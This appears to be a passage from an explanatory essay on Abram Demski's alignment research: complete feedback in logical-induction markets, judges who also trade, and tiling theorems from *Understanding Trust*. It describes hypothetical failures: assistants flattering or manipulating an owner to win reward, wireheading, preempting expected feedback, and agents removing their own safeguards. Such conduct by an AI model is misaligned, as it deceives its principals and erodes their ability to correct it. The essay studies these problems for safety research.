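In reinforcement learning, the owner can give feedback only on rewards, while the system also receives ordinary observations. All its other beliefs are latent, meaning it forms them only because they help it predict rewards and observations.

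If the owner can settle only bets about button presses, the market rewards traders for predicting her mistakes. Suppose one trader predicts that she will press the button when a letter is good, and another predicts when she will actually press it, taking into account flattery and her own mistakes. If she judges 100 letters and makes 10 mistakes, the first trader loses 10 bets and the second wins all 100. The second trader gets richer and gains more influence over the assistant, and more presses will not stop this. With complete feedback, the owner can insert a trader that bets against the second one.

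Complete feedback also changes how the assistant responds to feedback it expects to receive. A system trained by reward treats whatever its owner will reward as good. With complete feedback, the assistant accepts the feedback it has already received, and its owner can teach it which future feedback to trust. She should teach it not to trust feedback it would get by manipulating her, so that it has no reason to do so. Demski calls trustworthy feedback "legitimate", the word he had used for good changes of mind.

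If the assistant does trust her future feedback, it may act on that feedback before she gives it. For example, if it predicts that she will tell it tomorrow that doing nothing is best, it will stop working today. Demski's solution is for her to plan a more exact message, such as "from now on, do nothing until I tell you otherwise".

### Necessary but not enough

Demski argues that safety requires complete feedback because partial feedback can never rule out all malign hypotheses. In reinforcement learning, these include wireheading and manipulation. Other systems may learn to report what a person would believe instead of what is true. Paul Christiano had described this failure in work on getting AI systems to reveal what they know.

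It is not sufficient, because the trainer still has to find the malign traders and bet against them. Suppose a trader buys statements that lead the assistant to manipulate the trainer, and she then gives feedback that makes those statements look correct. The trader profits from the manipulation. She could counter it by inserting another trader, but only if she notices the manipulation before it changes her mind.

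Complete feedback clearly meets two of the nine criteria in *Learning Normativity*, though Demski did not score it against them. It accepts uncertain feedback, since the owner can insert a trader that pushes a price only as far as $0.70, or one with little money. It also accepts process-level feedback, since she can oppose a trader because of how it reasons, even if its predictions are good.

It nearly meets a third criterion, whole-process feedback. She can affect every belief and every trader, but perhaps not the rules by which the market sets prices and pays out winnings. Whether it meets some criteria depends on which traders she adds. For example, a trader that recognises a whole class of malign traders would make her feedback generalise, whereas C opposes only T. The market can also outbid her if she is wrong, so it needn't treat her feedback as perfect.

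Reinterpretable feedback remains the hardest to achieve. When the owner says "this letter is too blunt", someone has to turn her remark into a trader with a particular strategy and amount of money. If she meant something else, other traders can bet against that trader, but the market provides no general way to work out what she meant. The first quantilizer model had the same problem.

One reader asked how inserting a trader counts as feedback and wanted to see the mathematics. Demski agreed that the idea needed a better explanation. He had first written it as a quick private message.

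### Can people correct a belief that is accurate?

Another reader objected that corrigibility is about what a system wants, while logical induction is about what it believes. It would be odd to call an AI system corrigible because people could make it believe that the sky is green.

Demski replied that it is hard to separate the two. Suppose the assistant always does what it predicts it will do. It will then be right whether it predicts that it will write a short letter or a long one, so accuracy alone cannot determine which it predicts. A trader that always predicts long letters could then control the assistant without ever losing a bet.

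The reader was happy for people to choose between predictions that would each come true, but he worried about feedback that works against accuracy. If people made a system hold false beliefs about biological weapons, for example, the rest of its training would keep pushing it towards true ones and might get around the correction. He thought it safer to let the system have true beliefs and choose not to share them. Demski agreed that such a system should be able to refuse, and said he wasn't sure they disagreed.

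They did disagree about whether complete feedback is necessary. The reader thought designers could restrict a system's world model to a simple class of models, none of which has aims of its own. There would then be no malign hypotheses for feedback to remove. He also thought that observation-utility agents, which judge plans by their present values, could in principle avoid wireheading and manipulation. Demski had discussed those agents in 2018 and warned that a capable one could still manipulate whatever defines its values.

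The reader's suggestion is an exception to Demski's argument, which assumes a rich set of hypotheses. It helps less with large language models, because their developers do not choose the hypotheses that training produces. The reader excluded those models from his suggestion.

### Judges who also trade

In 2025 Demski tried to explain the thinking behind complete feedback. In Bayesian learning, predictions and evidence are different kinds of thing. The learner makes a prediction, receives an observation from the world, and raises the probability of what it observed to 1.

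In a market, the difference between predictions and evidence is less sharp. If Alice buys a share for $0.40 and sells it to Bob for $0.60, her purchase was a prediction that the price would rise, and the sale is evidence that she was right. But her purchase was also evidence to anyone who had sold at $0.30. Demski uses the word "judgement" for anything that can be both a prediction and evidence.

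The judge who settles a bet can be another trader. He settles a statement as true by offering to buy any number of shares in it for $1 each, so nobody will sell for less. A weaker judge could offer only $0.70, or stop after spending $50. The deductive process works like the first judge. A trader that buys statements because they are simple works like the weaker one, since people have some reason to trust simplicity but know that it can mislead.

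Demski describes a range of traders from "collectors" to "investors". Collectors buy what they consider true and don't care whether the price rises later. Investors try to predict what other traders will pay. A market needs some collectors, because if all traders only predicted each other, prices would have no connection to anything outside the market.

Demski thinks the deductive process is a collector that can safely have unlimited money, because it never reverses a decision. It only moves money from the traders who were wrong to those who were right. But suppose the collector is a judge with unlimited money, who buys ten shares for $10 on Monday and decides on Tuesday that the statement is false. He sells the shares back for nothing, and the other traders are $10 better off. If he keeps changing his mind, they can make as much money as they like by predicting when he will, and then use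 it to distort other prices. Two judges with unlimited money can also cause trouble if they disagree, since one will buy forever and the other will sell forever.

The owner of the letter-writing assistant changes her mind. If the trader that represents her has unlimited money, the other traders can profit from her inconsistency. If its money is limited, they may eventually outbid it, and the assistant will then ignore her feedback. Demski had already encountered this conflict between never ignoring people and being free to reinterpret them. In the market, it becomes a choice of how large a budget to give her trader, but the market doesn't determine the right amount.

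Demski thinks philosophy works like a market of judgements. An intuition counts as evidence against a theory, but a good theory can also lead people to give up the intuition. One reader objected that in mathematics, proofs eventually correct the traders, whereas philosophy has only the intuitions people started with. Different people might therefore reach different answers, even to questions that seem to have only one. Judgements about what makes a good letter have the same problem, since no deductive process will ever prove that a letter was too blunt.

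Demski also argued that developers can train current language models well on mathematics, where they can check the answers, but that on questions that are harder to judge, they may have no better evidence than the model's own arguments. He wants training methods that treat each argument as a judgement, which provides some evidence but must be weighed against other evidence.

### Agents that leave themselves alone

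Most of Demski's work since 2024 concerns trust between agents. Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* describes agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeating tiles on a floor. A property "tiles" if the agent doesn't want to change it when given the chance. The successor may be a later version of the same agent, so tiling is a precise form of robust delegation.

The usual reason to want such a result is safety. If an AI system's safeguards tile, the system will leave them in place, so its designers don't have to deny it every opportunity to remove them.

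Researchers first studied tiling in agents that act only when they can prove that an action is safe. Such agents are limited by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Under Löb's theorem, a proof system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P.

Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that uses the same proof system and takes an action whenever it can prove that the action is safe. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions that it can already prove safe itself, so it would have to check every action in advance. It could instead build a successor with a weaker proof system, whose reliability it can prove. But that successor would need to build a still weaker one, so each generation could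 prove less than the last.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) gives this as a reason for abandoning the proof-based approach. He also thinks it is more realistic to describe agents as maximising expected value than as proving that each action is safe. Others still find proofs promising. James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) suggests that an agent can trust its successor by proving that proofs of safety will exist later, instead of proving safety directly.

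### What *Understanding Trust* proves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for tiling results without this obstacle. In this paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it could. The agents studied follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

To show why this matters, they imagine that Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and under most decision theories it should refuse. An agent that follows one of those theories would want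 to rewrite itself before the toss, so its way of deciding does not tile. An updateless agent pays, so it has no need to rewrite itself.

The first theorem covers an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that how well the agent does depends only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any plan that involves rewriting itself, there is then a plan without rewriting that leads to the same behaviour and is worth just as much, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent has worked out everything in advance and has no unknown successor to trust. They want results in which an agent trusts a successor whose choices it cannot predict.

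The second theorem is about an agent that chooses one response at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that its other choice is red, then pressing red has an expected value of 0.9 × $5 = $4.50, and pressing green only 0.1 × $10 = $1. So it presses red, although it would do better by rewriting itself to press green both times. The theorem assumes such problems never arise. Demski and colleagues admit that this comes close to assuming that the agent already believes its decisions are good.

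The third theorem replaces that assumption with five others:

- Each act of rewriting changes only one response and cannot cause further rewriting.
- Rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as making that response without rewriting.
- The agent expects the result of its own search for the best option to be worth at least as much as the best option.
- The best response in one situation stays the best when the agent also responds well in the other.
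- The agent knows which rule it will use to decide, though it may not know what the rule will recommend.

Suppose the assistant has to answer a difficult letter tomorrow, and the best possible answer is worth 8. It could rewrite itself today to give a particular answer. By the second assumption, the rewrite is worth as much as that answer, which is at most 8. If it leaves itself alone, its decision rule will choose the answer tomorrow. It doesn't know what the rule will choose, but it expects the choice to be worth at least 8, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

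This is a better account of trust because the assistant relies on what it knows about its decision rule rather than on a list of its future actions. But the third assumption requires it to know the value of an answer before it knows which answer that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also note that the agent needs an unrealistic ability to reason about its own expectations, and that the limits on rewriting are severe. Some limit may be unavoidable for agents that learn, because they can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to themselves.

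They hope to make the results more realistic with logical induction, which describes agents that have not finished thinking. But an updateless agent follows the commitments it would have made at the start, and a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost anything. The agent could therefore be bound by plans it would have made when it had barely begun to think. *Understanding Trust* sketches some possible remedies but does not prove a theorem for such agents.

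### Trusting a person who may be wrong

*Understanding Trust* lists four uses for such results. An AI system might preserve its own safeguards, people might learn when to trust one, an AI system might trust people enough not to interfere when they correct it, and philosophers might use tiling to test theories of rationality. The theorems mainly address the first and last uses.

In all three proofs, the earlier and later agents have the same initial beliefs and the same utility function. The owner and her assistant share neither, and the assistant has to learn from presses and remarks that may be mistaken. The theorems don't cover remarks, what they mean or how the assistant could learn that the owner was wrong. They also apply to any utility function, so an assistant that values flattery would trust its later self to keep flattering.

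Demski recognised this limit before the results appeared. He wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers might solve the whole problem for agents with limited time without learning much about trust between people and AI systems. He expected the results to apply mainly to AI systems whose values are already fixed, so he planned to extend them to people who are unsure of their own values. In existing models of an assistant that learns what its owner wants, the owner usually already knows what she wants.

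Later stages of his plan would deal with several people who want different things, and with people and AI systems that describe the world in different concepts. He had raised each of these problems in his work on normativity, but the plan would start with simpler cases before returning to them.

London and Mohseni (2025) have proved related results about people whose values are not fixed. They point out that the best arguments for maximising expected utility assume stable values. In their models, agents that refine their preferences do better than agents that maximise their initial preferences, and when several agents bargain, the refinement tends to benefit all of them. These results give an agent a reason to keep its values open to improvement, but they don't give an assistant a way to identify which of its owner's changes of mind are improvements.

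The dispute about levels also came up again when a reader of *Seeking Collaborators* preferred research that keeps one level of the learning process fixed, because it might be easier to show that such a system would turn out well. Demski answered that designers who don't understand the algorithm a system has learned can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about changing the fixed level. As with Shah in 2021, the disagreement was partly about how much designers could find out before a system became dangerous.

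### After MIRI

Demski left MIRI in the summer of 2024. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team, which worked on the theory of agents. According to Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), MIRI closed the team as part of a strategy change. One reader of the newsletter thought MIRI had become mainly an advocate for pausing AI development, and was surprised that it would not keep supporting research to use the time a pause would provide.

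The closure was not a judgment on the normativity proposal, and several people inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to carry on with roughly the same research, which he did. He did lose time, because the discussions beforehand took up much of the first half of the year and afterwards he had to look for funding. He already described tiling as his main research programme, so the change of employer does not explain why he was no longer developing the nine criteria.

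In late 2024, Demski knew of nobody else who had studied tiling in the past and was still working on it. He recruited four people to work with him in spring 2025, and two of them became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*. He thought some of the remaining problems were ordinary mathematics, but that new theorems would also need new philosophical ideas. AI models seemed to him worse than useless for finding proofs, because they produced convincing but incorrect ones. The models have since become much better at mathematics, so the need for new philosophical ideas is now the more likely obstacle.

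Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026) describes a second paper that relaxes one of the first paper's assumptions. Instead of assuming that only certain actions modify the agent and that they always work, it gives any action some chance of disrupting the agent's thinking. Demski also reports that he has funding for 2026 and is looking for more for 2027. He places most of his hope for the next stage in Condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts. He hopes it will lead to definitions of agency, alignment and corrigibility that still work when a system changes the concepts it uses.

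None of these accounts of his plans mentions learning normativity by name. In May 2026, the posts on complete feedback and judgements were still the latest in *Pointing at Normativity*, his collection on the subject. He has continued to work on some of the proposal's questions without using its criteria as a list of requirements.

His most recent plan is closer to the original proposal than the theorems are. According to his profile at the research training programme MATS (*Abram Demski*), he has given less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something nearer to what happens in leading AI companies. He imagines two logical inductors, one representing human progress in science and philosophy and the other AI progress, and asks when the first should trust the second. The human side is now also a learner, whose beliefs may be wrong and can improve.

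Two logical inductors, like the rational people in Jeffrey's theory, need not agree on questions that no later evidence settles, such as what a good letter should say. For such questions, the model still lacks an account of what evidence would entitle people to trust the AI's judgement when it differs from their own.
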